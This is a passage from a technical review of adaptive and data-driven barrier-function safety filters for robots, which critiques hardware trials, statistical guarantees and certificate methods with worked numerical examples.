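Because training runs in a separate loop, the filter always uses a model fitted to older data. Pan and colleagues measure the resulting error on readings that the current model has not trained on, and discard these readings whenever a new model arrives. With two new models and 100 readings per second, each error bound is based on at most about 50 readings, and on far fewer just after the model changes. If the control loop starts using a new model before the next calibration, it may apply the old model's margin for up to a tenth of a second.

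In the flight tests, the controller ran at 120 Hz, and a laptop with an Intel Core Ultra 9 275HX processor served as the base station. The paper gives the loop rates but not the time each calculation took, so it is unclear how much spare time was left in each cycle.

### Motion between commands

Even an instant calculation leaves a gap in the proof, because the machine keeps moving while the computer holds each command. Consider the car at 20 m/s and 40 metres, with γ = 1 and no residual. The filter commands −1.11 m/s², which makes h' + h exactly zero. While the car holds this command, h' + h changes at a rate of

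(14 − v) − 2.8a = −6 + 3.11 = −2.89 per second.

After 0.1 seconds, the car misses the condition by about 0.29 m/s.

Lederer, Begzadić and colleagues cover this error with an additional margin φT, where T is the time between commands. The constant φ is the limit on how fast the terms of the condition can change with the state, multiplied by the limit on how fast the state can change with time. The second limit exists only if the input is bounded, since an unlimited command could move the machine any distance within one step.

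For the car, with speeds of up to 24 m/s and accelerations of up to 6 m/s² in either direction, h' + h can fall by at most 26.8 per second. The filter must then require this much additional braking:

| Time between commands | Additional braking |
|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.49 m/s² |
| 0.01 s | 0.15 m/s² |
| 0.001 s | 0.015 m/s² |

The margin for 0.1 seconds is about nine times what the car needed in the example, because it allows for full acceleration at top speed.

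In the simulation by Lederer, Begzadić and colleagues, the car kept a considerably larger gap with T = 0.01 s than with continuous control. It also did not reach its desired speed when the road ahead was clear, because the larger margin made the filter brake when it collected data. With T = 0.0001 s, the difference almost disappeared. Part of the effect may come from their loose limit on the unknown drift, which they set to 49,000 although the rolling resistance in their model slows the car by only about 0.3 m/s² at 24 m/s.

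At a time step of 0.0001 seconds, the filter must compute 10,000 commands per second. This rate is plausible because the filter takes a reading only when its model of the input's effect becomes too uncertain, which keeps the number of data points small. With about 100 points, 10,000 variance queries per second take 10⁸ operations, compared with 10¹² for 10,000 points.

The proof by Gutierrez and Hoagg assumes continuous control and includes no margin for motion between commands, although their simulations hold each command for a millisecond. A margin has to cover computing time as well as the time T between commands. If the filter needs 2 milliseconds to turn a reading into a command, the machine has already moved for 2 milliseconds when the command takes effect.

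## Hardware demonstrations and what they establish

A trial on a real machine includes effects that simulators often leave out, such as sensor noise, friction and delay. How much it shows about an adaptive filter depends on whether the model learns during the run or engineers train it on recordings between runs, and on whether the filter subtracts a margin that holds with a stated probability or only corrects the predicted mean. In some trials no filter is active, because the engineers used it only to train the policy.

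Few trials combine learning during the run, a margin that holds with a stated probability, and an active filter. The flights of Neural Barriers, the conformal filter described earlier, combine all three, so they deserve the closest look.

### Neural Barriers in the wind

Pan and colleagues flew the filter on a Crazyflie 2.1, a 38-gram quadrotor, while three box fans blew air at it at 7.6 m/s. The quadrotor had to complete a figure-eight every 25 seconds and stay at least 1 metre from the centres of two obstacles 3 metres apart. The planned path passed within 0.8 metres of each centre, so the filter had to intervene on every lap.

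For the flights, Pan and colleagues enlarged the neural network from 16 to 64 neurons per layer and trained it on up to 60 seconds of data. They computed the error bound from about the last second of readings, with a coverage target of 90 percent.

Two versions learned only in flight, one starting to train after 500 readings (about 4 seconds) and the other after 2,400 (20 seconds). Two more versions flew with a network already trained on 150 or 300 seconds of earlier flight. These were compared with a robust filter, which estimated only a limit on the disturbance and allowed for the worst case within it, and two parametric filters, which fitted a few coefficients, assuming that the disturbance was either constant or proportional to position.

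The table gives averages over five flights with each filter:

| Filter | Lowest h | Time with h < 0 | Average distance from obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, no wind | 0.07 | 0.00% | 0.13 m |
| Robust | 0.02 | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
| Parametric, proportional to position | −0.11 | 53.14% | 0.06 m |
| Parametric, constant | −0.14 | 53.01% | 0.06 m |
| Neural, from 500 readings | −0.23 | 1.43% | 0.18 m |
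| Neural, from 2,400 readings | −0.01 | 0.38% | 0.16 m |
| Neural, pre-trained on 150 s | −0.03 | 0.41% | 0.14 m |
| Neural, pre-trained on 300 s | −0.05 | 1.38% | 0.12 m |

The percentages are shares of flight time, so in a 150-second flight, 1.43 percent is about 2.1 seconds and 0.38 percent is about 0.6 seconds. In the simulations, h was the squared distance from the obstacle's centre minus the squared limit. If the flights used the same function, a value of −0.23 means the quadrotor was about 12 cm inside the 1-metre limit, and −0.01 means it was about half a centimetre inside.

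The robust filter's average minimum is positive, but at least one of its five flights crossed the limit, because the filter spent 0.06 percent of the time in violation.

The neural filters clearly did better than the parametric ones, which violated the limit for more than half of each flight. The neural filters let the vehicle fly 9 to 15 cm closer to the obstacles than the robust filter did, which was the purpose of learning. But they all spent more time in violation, so the robust filter was the better choice for safety alone.

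Waiting for more data before the first training round seems to have helped, since the version that started training after only 500 readings had the deepest violations of any filter. More pre-training did not help. The version pre-trained on 300 seconds of data flew closer to the obstacles than the one pre-trained on 150 seconds and violated the limit for longer. Either difference could be partly chance, because each filter had only five flights and there are no figures for the spread between flights.

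### Comparing the flights with the guarantee

Pan and colleagues claim that the quadrotor stays in the safe set at all times with a probability of at least 90 percent. As explained earlier, the theory of weighted conformal prediction does not support this claim for a whole run. The claim means that at least nine flights in ten should have no violation, so the time in violation would be the wrong figure to test it with even if the theory did support it.

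An average of 0.38 percent could come from one flight with 2.9 seconds of violations and four clean ones, or from five flights with about 0.6 seconds each. If one flight in ten fails, a set of five contains at least one failure 41 percent of the time, so a single bad flight would be unremarkable, but all five would fail only once in 100,000 sets. Pan and colleagues do not report how many flights had a violation. They write that the pre-trained filter preserved safety throughout the experiment, which contradicts their own figures of 0.41 and 1.38 percent.

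Pan and colleagues also used the less rigorous of their two error bounds in the flights. It treats differences between successive velocity estimates as the true residual, and they smoothed these differences because they were noisy. No flight has used the other, wider bound, which would probably have made this course impossible. In one of the simulations described earlier, the robot using that bound stayed 1.10 metres from the obstacle's surface on average, but the gap between the two forbidden zones in the flight course was only 1 metre wide.

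### The 2025 version without an error bound

An earlier version of the filter used the neural network but had no margin for the network's errors. Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2025), in *Online Learning-Enhanced High Order Adaptive Safety Control*, flew it on the same type of quadrotor in wind of 18 km/h (5 m/s), which a tower fan blew across a strip of the course about 0.55 metres wide. The reference path was a circle with a radius of 0.8 metres, but the quadrotor had to stay at least 1 metre from the centre, so the filter had to hold it at the edge of the safe set all the way round.

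Each filter was flown ten times, and the evaluation covered only the parts of the circle where the wind had a significant effect. In those parts, a filter with no adaptation violated the safety constraint 31.1 percent of the time. The version that learned in flight did slightly worse, at 35.3 percent, and had the deepest violations, about 33 cm if h was again a difference of squared distances. A version pre-trained on 350 seconds of flight reduced the time in violation to 15.9 percent. The parametric filters had rates of 45 and 47 percent.

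The online version improved as it learned. After the first minute, its average distance from the boundary in the windy parts was 4.3 cm, compared with 8.3 cm for the filter without adaptation. This shows that the network learned something useful about the wind, but the distance is measured on both sides of the boundary, so a small value does not mean the quadrotor was safe.

The drop from 35.3 percent to 0.38 percent may not be due to the conformal margin, because other conditions changed too. The later figures cover whole flights, including the parts with little wind. The course and the fans were different, the training data grew from 10 to 60 seconds, and the first training round started later. Neither paper compares flights of the same network on the same course with and without the margin, which would be a fair test of its effect.

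Training times in the 2025 paper also cast some doubt on the 2 Hz training rate given earlier for Neural Barriers. A network with 16 neurons per layer took 0.55 seconds to train on 10 seconds of data, which is close to that rate, but one with 64 took 1.33 seconds. The 2026 flights used the larger network with up to six times as much data, so new models may have arrived less often than twice per second.

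### A vibrating robot and a walking one

Robots were learning with barrier filters in place well before these flights. *Barrier-Certified Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Brushbot Navigation* (Ohnishi et al., 2018) describes an experiment with a brushbot, a small robot that moves when two motors shake the brushes it stands on. Its motion depends on the state of the brushes and the floor, and no simulator for it exists. The robot had to learn to drive to the centre of a rectangular area without leaving the area, and it updated its dynamics model during the run.

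The brushbot can only drive forward, so it could reach the edge of the area while facing outward and have no safe command left. The barrier therefore depends on the robot's heading as well as its position, which makes the robot turn inward before it reaches the edge.

Their theorem shows that if the dynamics change suddenly and the robot leaves the safe set, the filter and the learning algorithm together bring it back, provided that some allowed input always meets the condition for the current model with a small fixed margin. The theorem gives no probability that the robot stays in the safe set. They first tested recovery on a simulated quadrotor whose thrust suddenly became five times as strong. Their learning algorithm returned it to the safe set, while a GP-based one approached the set only slowly.

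In *Episodic Learning for Safe Bipedal Locomotion with Control Barrier Functions*, Csomay-Shanklin, Cosner and colleagues (2021) trained their model between runs. Their robot, AMBER-3M, is 137 cm tall, weighs 22 kg and walks on two point feet. It had to place each foot on a stepping stone, and the barrier kept the foot within a horizontal range that narrowed to the width of the stone as the step ended. They describe the trial as the first experimental use of CBFs for safety-critical control on a bipedal robot.

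Joint friction and errors in the mass and inertia values made the nominal model inaccurate. After each run, a neural network learned the difference between the measured and predicted h', and the next run used the corrected prediction. Over two rounds of learning, the largest violation fell from 9.2 to 1.9 cm.

A walking robot cannot try varied motor torques without falling, so the data did not show how the error depends on them. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues therefore learned the error as a function of the state alone, under the controller that had produced the data. Each correction changes the controller, which changes the error, so the method needs several rounds. They left for future work the question of whether the rounds converge.

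The filter corrects only the mean. To allow for the remaining error, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues built the stones 10 cm wide but set their width to 8 cm in the controller. If the extra width was split evenly, it added 1 cm on each side, less than the largest remaining violation. The robot still crossed the stones, perhaps because that violation occurred before the foot landed. In simulation, they also tried a constant worst-case margin, which kept every step safe but made the robot stamp its feet and bend its torso too far.

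The trial of the full-size truck described earlier is similar, because the engineers measured the truck's response errors and then redesigned the filter. Both trials show that data from a real machine can be used to repair a barrier filter, but not that a filter can safely repair itself while the machine is in use.

### Humanoids

*SHIELD* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) puts a filter on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot 1.32 metres tall and weighing about 40 kg. The filter adjusts the walking velocity requested from an existing controller, which moves the joints. In the nominal model, the robot moves at exactly the requested velocity, so the residual is the controller's tracking error.

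A neural network, trained on about six minutes of recorded walking with each of two controllers, generates random samples of the tracking error. On the robot, it takes the last four states and commands as input and predicts the mean and spread of the error 0.83 times per second, while the filter runs at 100 Hz. The prediction changes as the robot walks, but the network is not trained further.

SHIELD's filter requires the expected value of h at the next step to be at least a set fraction of h's current value. A theorem bounds the probability of leaving the safe set within K steps in terms of that fraction, the variance of h and the largest drop of h below its expected value in one step. An engineer can choose an acceptable risk and solve for the fraction.

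The risk applies to each block of K steps, so the total risk grows the longer the robot runs. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, K was 10 and each step lasted 0.01 seconds. A one-minute walk would contain 600 blocks, and limiting the total risk to 5 percent would require a risk of about 0.008 percent per block. The theorem also holds only if the limits on the variance and the largest drop are true. Yang and colleagues estimate the variance limit from recorded data and the drop limit from the length of the robot's steps. Their proof for the obstacle barrier covers only one obstacle.

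In the indoor trials, the robot followed a planned path past fixed obstacles. Without a filter, tracking errors caused it to hit them. With a barrier filter that ignored the tracking error, the robot either hit an obstacle or, at a more cautious setting, took almost twice as long to reach the goal. With SHIELD, it passed without contact. Outdoors, a person steered the robot towards pedestrians with a joystick, or left it standing until someone came too close, and the filter kept it clear of people in both cases. Yang and colleagues do not report the number of runs, so these trials show that the method can work on a humanoid but cannot confirm any particular risk level.

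The hardware trials of CBF-RL, which applies a filter only during training, used the same robot. The robot avoided obstacles even when the velocity command pointed straight at them, and it climbed stairs made of wooden pallets. On 30 cm steps, it caught its feet and stumbled with a policy trained without the barrier terms, but climbed up and down with one trained with them. Yang and colleagues present these as example runs and give no success rates. The runs are evidence for the policy itself, since no filter was active to correct a bad command.

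### How many runs a safety claim needs

Suppose a developer claims that at least 95 percent of runs are safe. If the true figure were only 95 percent, n independent runs would all be safe with probability 0.95ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the claim holds, the developer needs enough runs to bring this probability down to 0.05, which takes 59 runs without a failure. The table gives the number of runs for other claims and for tests with one failure:

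| Claimed share of safe runs | Runs needed with no failure | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

None of the trials above reports this many runs. Five flights without a violation would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 45 percent, and ten with a rate as high as 26 percent. Each neural filter in the 2026 flights had at least one flight with a violation, so five flights are too few to show that even half of all flights are safe.

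Counting readings instead of flights does not solve the problem, because the readings are not independent. A 150-second flight at 120 Hz produces 18,000 readings, but a single gust can push dozens of consecutive readings below zero. Passes by an obstacle would be a better unit. The figure-eight has about 12 per flight, or 60 in five flights. If all 60 were clean and independent, they would be just enough to support a claim that a single pass is safe with 95 percent probability. But at that probability, a flight with 12 passes would be safe only 54 percent of the time.

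A filter that learns in flight also changes between the first pass and the last. Counting whole flights instead of passes avoids this problem if each flight starts with an untrained network, because every flight then tests the same learning process. Flying the 2026 course 299 times would take about 12.5 hours in the air, which is tedious but possible with a 38-gram quadrotor. Running that many trials with a 40 kg humanoid would be much harder, because each failure might damage the robot or injure someone.

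Smaller trials can still expose failures that simulations missed and reveal large differences, such as the one between 53 and 0.38 percent of the time in violation. They are too small to distinguish 0.38 from 0.41 percent.

### Who chose the wind

A statistical test also assumes that the developers did not tune the filter to the test runs. Pan and colleagues changed the network size to capture the wind, raised the coverage target from 60 to 90 percent to prevent collisions, and added smoothing and a delayed start. These changes are sensible, but the researchers do not say whether they made them before the reported flights. If earlier flights in the same wind guided the choices, the results are for a filter tuned to three specific fans.

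A test would be stronger if the developers fixed every setting before someone else placed the fans or attached a weight the developers had not seen. The trials on AMBER-3M and the G1 are better in one respect, because the main model error came from the robot itself rather than from a disturbance the researchers designed. But the researchers still chose the stones and most of the obstacles.

### What motion capture supplied

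In both sets of quadrotor flights, cameras around the room measured the quadrotor's position 100 or 120 times per second, and a filter estimated its velocity from these measurements. The software also had the exact locations of the forbidden zones. The brushbot relied on motion capture too, with a reading every 0.3 seconds.

Accurate positions make it easier to see what the learning contributes, but they remove a source of error that most robots face. Near the 1-metre limit, a position error of 5 cm changes h by about 0.1, ten times the average lowest value of h with the best neural filter. The conformal margin might not cover such an error. If the offset were constant, the velocity estimates would still be correct, so the model's predictions would look accurate while the quadrotor flew 5 cm too close.

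The humanoid trials are more realistic in this respect. SHIELD detected obstacles with a laser scanner and located the robot with an onboard tracking camera. The CBF-RL robot detected obstacles with a depth camera but climbed the stairs using only measurements of its own joints and motion.

### Proofs without trials

The filters with the most careful error bounds have mostly been demonstrated only in simulation. Castañeda et al., Capone et al., Lederer et al., Gutierrez and Hoagg, and Leung and Paré all demonstrated their GP filters on simulated systems. Some obstacles to hardware demonstrations are practical, such as the very high sampling rates and strong inputs that some proofs require.

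The filters that have run on hardware either make no formal claim about model error or make one that their theory only partly supports. A simulation can check that a proof and its code agree, but it usually builds in the proof's assumptions. For example, *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (Rahmadiansah, 2026) proves that a filter without learning is safe as long as its QP stays feasible, then simulates the quadrotor as a point that accelerates exactly as commanded. The simulated quadrotor stayed outside the obstacles' safety margins by 0 to 1 millimetre. On the real quadrotor in the wind, even the best neural filter missed its limit by about 5 millimetres on average.

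## Barrier certificates computed from trajectory data without a fitted model

The filters described so far estimate the system dynamics and then apply the barrier condition to that estimate. The alternative is to apply the condition directly to recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, the command that followed and the next state. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) calls this the direct approach, and the use of a fitted model the indirect one.

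Suppose the car records a speed of 20 m/s and a gap of 40 metres, and a tenth of a second later a speed of 19.88 m/s and a gap of 39.4 metres. The safety function h = z − 1.8v has fallen from 4 to 3.62. With η = 0.1, the discrete barrier condition allows a fall to 3.6, so this transition meets it. The check uses neither f nor g, and the second measurement already includes the effect of any slope in the road.

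However, the check covers only one state and one command. Extending it to other states and commands requires an assumption, such as a limit on how fast the dynamics change from state to state, or a known form for the equations together with a limit on the noise. Methods described as working "without a model" therefore still need such assumptions, even though they don't estimate f and g.

### Extending the condition between samples

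For a machine with a fixed controller, a sampled-constraint method chooses the parameters of h by solving

maximize m subject to h(xᵢ⁺) − (1 − η)h(xᵢ) ≥ m for every sample i.

Here xᵢ⁺ is the state that followed xᵢ. Further constraints keep h positive where the machine starts and negative where it would be unsafe. They also limit the size of h, because otherwise scaling up h would scale up m.

Suppose the left side of the condition has Lipschitz constant L, meaning it changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the condition holds with margin m at every sample, and every state lies within m/L of a sample, it holds at every state. With L = 10 and m = 0.1, that distance is 0.01. If distance is measured as the largest difference in any coordinate, grid cells can be 0.02 wide, so a unit cube needs 50 points per dimension, or 2,500 points in two dimensions and 1.6 × 10¹⁰ in six. At 100 readings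 per second, sampling the six-dimensional grid would take about five years, even if someone could start the machine at exactly the right state each time. A certificate that covers different commands also needs a grid over the inputs.

This growth also occurs with random sampling. *Data-driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021) sets the permitted probability of a violation at (ε/L)ⁿ, where ε is the tolerance and n is the number of dimensions. With ε = 0.1 and L = 10, this probability is one in 10,000 for two dimensions and one in a trillion for six. The number of samples needed is roughly inversely proportional to it.

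The guarantee also depends on the Lipschitz constant L, which is hard to obtain for unknown dynamics. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) suggests sampling many pairs of states and taking the steepest slope between them, but this gives a lower bound on L, and a proof needs an upper bound. *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (2021) fits an extreme-value distribution to the sampled slopes to estimate the largest possible slope, which assumes that the unseen slopes follow the same pattern. It also derives an upper bound for quadratic barriers xᵀPx, but that bound depends on P, which is itself chosen using the bound.

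Samari and colleagues describe monotonicity as a way to avoid Lipschitz constants in some systems. For example, suppose harder braking always leaves the car slower at the next step. If a recorded command of −2 m/s² met the condition in a given state, every harder braking command in that state also meets it.

### Accepting a small risk

The scenario approach finds a certificate that fits randomly drawn samples, then bounds the probability that a new sample from the same distribution violates it. This does not guarantee that the certificate holds at every state. *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) uses whole trajectories as samples. It trains a neural network by repeatedly reducing the worst violation of the certificate conditions, and keeps a list of the trajectories that influenced the result. Training on that list alone would produce the same network,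 and a shorter list gives a smaller bound on the violation probability.

With 1,000 trajectories, the bound for a two-dimensional test system was 4.4 percent at 99.999 percent confidence. For an eight-dimensional system it was 1.9 percent, so the bound does not have to grow with the number of state variables. But it can be very loose: in a version of the first system where some trajectories entered the unsafe region, the bound was 38.7 percent, while only 1.3 percent of new trajectories were unsafe.

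The simpler test of checking whether all 1,000 trajectories stay safe, as in the run counts for hardware trials, gives a stronger bound. If they all do, the risk is at most about 1.1 percent at the same confidence. This test took 6 seconds for the two-dimensional system, compared with about two hours for the certificate. Computing the certificate produces a barrier function, which could help in designing a controller, but Rickard and colleagues have not yet used it for that.

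In a comparison on a two-dimensional motor, an earlier method based on Lipschitz constants used 257,149 transitions to certify with 99 percent confidence that every trajectory is safe. The scenario method used 1,000 trajectories to certify, with the same confidence, that at least 99 percent are safe. The difference in data is smaller than it looks because each trajectory contains many transitions, and the scenario method's guarantee is weaker. On a four-dimensional system, the earlier method could guarantee a confidence of only 10⁻³⁰ with 10¹⁹ samples, which is too low to be useful, while the scenario method bounded the risk at 2 percent with 1,000 trajectories.

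The scenario bound needs no Lipschitz constant in discrete time. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) extends the approach to continuous time. It assumes Lipschitz continuous dynamics because the data contain only selected points of each trajectory, and the system also moves between them.

A scenario certificate is hard to update during operation because its bound assumes independent trajectories under one fixed controller. An adapting filter breaks this assumption, as it does for conformal prediction. A Lipschitz certificate can use new transitions from any source, but a running machine will rarely visit all the missing grid cells. Samari and colleagues consider both approaches suited mainly to simulators.

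### Certifying every system that fits the data

When an engineer knows the form of the equations, far fewer data may be enough. Luppi, Bisoffi and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven design of safe control for polynomial systems*, consider systems of the form

x' = AZ(x) + BW(x)u.

Z and W contain the monomials (products of powers of the state variables) that may appear, and A and B are unknown constant matrices. Each measurement of the state, input and rate of change rules out every pair (A, B) that could explain it only with noise above the assumed limit. The method certifies all remaining pairs without choosing one as its model.

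In the car example, suppose v' = ba + d, where b and d are unknown constants and measurement errors are at most 0.1 m/s². Coasting (a = 0) gives a reading of 0.5 m/s², so d lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Braking at a = −2 m/s² gives a reading of −1.5 m/s², so −2b + d lies between −1.6 and −1.4. At 20 m/s and 40 metres, with γ = 1, the car needs ba + d ≤ −1.11 for every pair (b, d) consistent with both readings. The worst pair is b = 1 and d = 0.6, which requires a ≤ −1.71 m/s². Using separate ranges for b and d would tighten the limit to −1.90 m/s², because they include b = 0.9 with d = 0.6, a pair that the second reading rules out. If the true values are b = 1 and d = 0.5, the exact limit is −1.61 m/s².

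Luppi and colleagues use the same principle to find a safe set and a controller together. With h positive inside the safe set, they look for polynomials h, K and ℓ such that the controller u = K(x) gives

h' + ℓ(x)h ≥ ε

at every state and for every remaining pair (A, B). This is the barrier condition with a polynomial ℓ in place of γ and a small margin ε. Checking that a polynomial is never negative is generally intractable, so they require it to be a sum of squares, which a computer can check by solving a convex problem with matrix inequalities. The unknown polynomials multiply each other, so the algorithm alternates between two such problems, enlarging the safe set within limits that the engineer specifies. It also encloses the remaining pairs in an ellipsoid, which makes the result somewhat more conservative.

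If the monomials and the noise bound are correct, the guarantee holds with certainty and needs no Lipschitz constant. It covers the system without disturbances, even though the data contain them. The margin ε also covers disturbances of size up to √ω if the norm of the gradient of h is at most ε/√ω everywhere on the boundary. Luppi and colleagues tested the design in simulation on two cars driving in a platoon. Nejati, Zhong, Caccamo and Zamani developed control barrier certificates for polynomial systems in 2022. *From a Single Trajectory to Safety Controller Synthesis* (2024) treats discrete-time polynomial systems using data from one trajectory.

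One trajectory is enough only if it is varied. With only the hundred readings at +1 m/s² from the earlier example, some of the remaining pairs describe cars whose brakes do nothing. The program then has no solution, and the engineer learns that the data are insufficient. Leaving out a monomial that the true dynamics contain is more dangerous. If no pair fits the readings, the error is obvious, but if a wrong pair fits them, the program may certify an unsafe controller.

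New data can only rule out more pairs, so an existing certificate stays valid as long as the machine does not change. Using the new data to enlarge the safe set requires solving the sum-of-squares problems again. These problems grow quickly with the number of states and the polynomial degree, so they are better solved during pauses in operation than in the control loop.

### Barriers trained on recordings

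Neural networks can represent barriers for more complicated machines, but training alone does not prove that they are valid. One danger is that a network trained on recordings may give a high safety value to a state unlike any it has seen. Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, add a penalty against this. Their training problem minimizes a sum of penalties for wrong signs of h at labelled states, for violations of the barrier condition along safe transitions, and for several related errors. The new penalty takes random commands from each safe state, predicts the next states x'ᵥ, and adds

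τ ln Σ exp(h(x'ᵥ)/τ),

a smooth version of the highest h among them, where τ controls the smoothness. Lowering it keeps h low where there are no recordings, so the filter tends to hold the machine close to the data. The predictions come from a learned dynamics model, which the filter's QP also uses, so this method does fit a model.

In a navigation task with camera images, a controller that imitated the recordings collided in 36 percent of runs. An ordinary neural barrier reduced this to 6 percent, and the conservative barrier had no collisions in 50 runs. On a simulated swimming robot, the ordinary barrier raised the average safety cost over five controllers from 1.49 to 2.34, while the conservative one lowered it to 0.59. Costs below 1 counted as safe, but one of the five controllers still had a cost of 1.40 with the conservative barrier. Tabbara and Sibai offer no formal guarantee.

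Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, remove the model from the training of the barrier but not from the filter. Let s(x) be the safety margin at a state, such as the distance to an obstacle. They train h(x) towards the target

(1 − c)s(x) + c min{s(x), h(x⁺)},

where c is a discount slightly below 1 and x⁺ is the recorded next state. A state therefore gets a low value if it is close to danger or leads to a state with a low value. The training penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, so h reflects the better recorded outcomes from similar states rather than the average one.

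At run time, the QP needs the Lie derivatives of h, so Tayal and colleagues fit a neural network to the dynamics after all. They tested three combinations on a simulated ground vehicle:

| Barrier training | Dynamics in the QP | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded transitions | Learned | 98.28% |
| Recorded transitions | True | 99.52% |
| Learned dynamics | Learned | 94.64% |

The first and third rows both use learned dynamics in the QP, so the difference of 3.6 percentage points between them shows how much training the barrier through the model worsens the result. Errors in the QP's model worsen it by only about 1.2 points. Tayal and colleagues prove invariance for one step with an exact barrier and exact derivatives, and state that in practice their "guarantees remain empirical". Both offline methods train the barrier before deployment and do not update it while the machine runs.

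### Scoring commands directly

A state-action barrier removes the model from the filter too. It is a function Q(x, u) that scores a command in a given state, and the filter solves

minimize ‖u − k(x)‖² subject to Q(x, u) ≥ 0.

In the car example, Q could be h(next state) − 0.9h(state). At 20 m/s and 40 metres on a level road, Q equals −0.2 − 0.18a, which is at least zero when a ≤ −1.11 m/s². On the 5 percent downhill slope, Q equals −0.29 − 0.18a, so a must be at most −1.61 m/s². A learning algorithm can fit Q to recorded transitions without estimating the slope.

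He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*, train such a function from an expert controller or by reinforcement learning. With positive values for safety, the expert version maximizes the integral of a second function p(x), subject to

Q(x, expert's command) ≥ βp(x) and p(next state) ≥ Q(x, u),

with β between 0 and 1. It also keeps p at or below zero outside the states from which the expert is safe. When p is positive, the expert's command passes the filter, and every command that passes leads to a state where p is again at least zero.

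If training leaves errors of up to ε in these conditions, the filter must relax its constraint to Q ≥ −ε(1 + β)/(1 − β), and the engineer must tighten the original safety limits by 2ε/(1 − β). In a simulation where a vehicle's speed had to stay between 0 and 1, with ε = 0.083 and β = 0.1, the tightening is 0.18. With β = 0.9 it would be 1.66, and no speed would satisfy the tightened limits.

He and colleagues measured ε on the training samples and used Hoeffding's inequality to conclude with high confidence that the conditions hold everywhere. The inequality can bound the share of states that violate a condition but cannot rule out violations, and it requires samples not used in training.

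The reinforcement-learning version has no such theorem, but it produced a larger safe set, so He and colleagues used it for their main comparison. From 141 starting states, a controller that ignored obstacles was safe in 58 percent of runs. Adding a filter with a fitted model raised this to 79 percent, and adding the state-action filter instead raised it to 100 percent. With a second controller, the figures were 71, 79 and 96 percent. The fitted model may not explain the whole difference between the filters. The state-action barrier included a safety margin of 0.2, while He and colleagues describe none for the other filter, whose barrier covered only the next second.

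Training used a million random transitions from a region that included unsafe states. He and colleagues acknowledge that collecting such data inevitably violates the safety constraints. Reinforcement learning could in principle continue to update Q during operation, but the proof for the expert version would then need a new value of ε after every update.

### Learning the barrier and the dynamics together

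Dai, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2023) start with a conservative handmade barrier and a nominal model, and train neural networks to correct both. The barrier's training penalizes barrier values with the wrong sign and violations of the barrier condition, which are calculated with the current dynamics model. The dynamics model is trained so that its predicted derivative of the barrier function h matches the change in h between recorded states. Training happens between episodes, in a simulator or a dedicated test area, and the filter is used only after training has finished.

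In one simulation, a robot arm's two links were 25 percent longer than in the nominal model. With both corrections, the arm reached its target without touching a wall. With only the barrier corrected, it hit the wall. The learned barrier was correctly negative there, but the filter could not calculate commands to bring the arm back.

Dai and colleagues bound the error of the whole dynamics model using the error in h', but this does not follow, because h' depends only on motion along the gradient of h. A model can be wrong in every other direction and still predict h' perfectly. In their simulation, for example, a wheeled robot's learned dynamics often differed from the true ones, but the robot still avoided the obstacle because the errors lay mostly in directions that hardly affected h.

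### Compared with learning the dynamics first

The amount of data a method needs depends heavily on what the engineer already knows:

| Method and machine | Data | Known in advance |
|---|---|---|
| GP filter of Aali and Liu, car following | 119 samples | Barrier and nominal model |
| Rickard and colleagues, two-dimensional motor | 1,000 trajectories | Fixed controller |
| Earlier Lipschitz method, same motor | 257,149 transitions | Fixed controller and Lipschitz constants |
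| He and colleagues, vehicle with four state variables | 1,000,000 transitions | Safety limits |

These are different tasks, so we can't rank the methods by these counts. But a barrier and a nominal model provide information that the other methods have to learn from data, and a GP filter that has both can start with about a hundred samples. Sum-of-squares methods can also work with little data if the engineer knows the right monomials.

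A dynamics model is more useful when the safe set changes. If someone moves an obstacle, the engineer can keep the model and replace h, provided the new h is a valid barrier. The engineer can also reuse the matrices that remain in a sum-of-squares method, but has to solve for a new certificate. A state-action barrier combines the obstacle and the dynamics in one function, so it needs retraining, perhaps on the old recordings with new labels. Dai and colleagues' model may also need retraining, because a new h has a different gradient, which exposes errors that the old one hid.

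The methods also differ in how they indicate a lack of knowledge. A GP's standard deviation rises away from its data, and a sum-of-squares program has no solution when too many systems fit the data. A scenario certificate gives one risk figure for the whole distribution of starting states and no warning about a particular state. A neural barrier returns a value for any state, however far it is from the data. The conservative penalty of Tabbara and Sibai lowers the values far from the data but does not guarantee that they are negative. A state-action barrier has the same problem with commands, and any unsafe command to which the network assigns too high a value will pass the filter unchanged.

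## Which requirements barrier filters and temporal-logic shields can express

All the filters so far enforce the same kind of requirement, which is that the machine stays in a set. Many useful requirements also concern the order or timing of events:

| Kind of requirement | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in a set | Never leave the warehouse floor | G floor |
| Safety with memory | After entering A, never enter B | G(A → G ¬B) |
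| Bounded response | Reach the charger within 20 s of a low-battery signal | G(low → F[0,20] charger) |
| Unbounded liveness | Keep returning to base | G F base |

G means "always", F means "eventually", ¬ means "not" and → means "implies". Linear temporal logic (LTL) applies formulas with these symbols to sequences of discrete steps. Signal temporal logic (STL) applies them to real-valued signals and can attach a time interval to an operator, as in F[0,20]. Its basic statements have the form h(x) ≥ 0, the same form used to define a safe set. For example, "charger" could mean that 1 metre minus the distance to the charger is at least zero.

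Every requirement in the table except the last is a safety property, which Alshiekh and colleagues define as one whose violations all become irreparable after a finite time. A robot that enters B after A has permanently broken the rule, as has one that hasn't reached the charger after 20 seconds. But a robot that has stayed away from base for a year could still meet the last requirement if it returns tomorrow and keeps returning.

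### Why memory needs extra state

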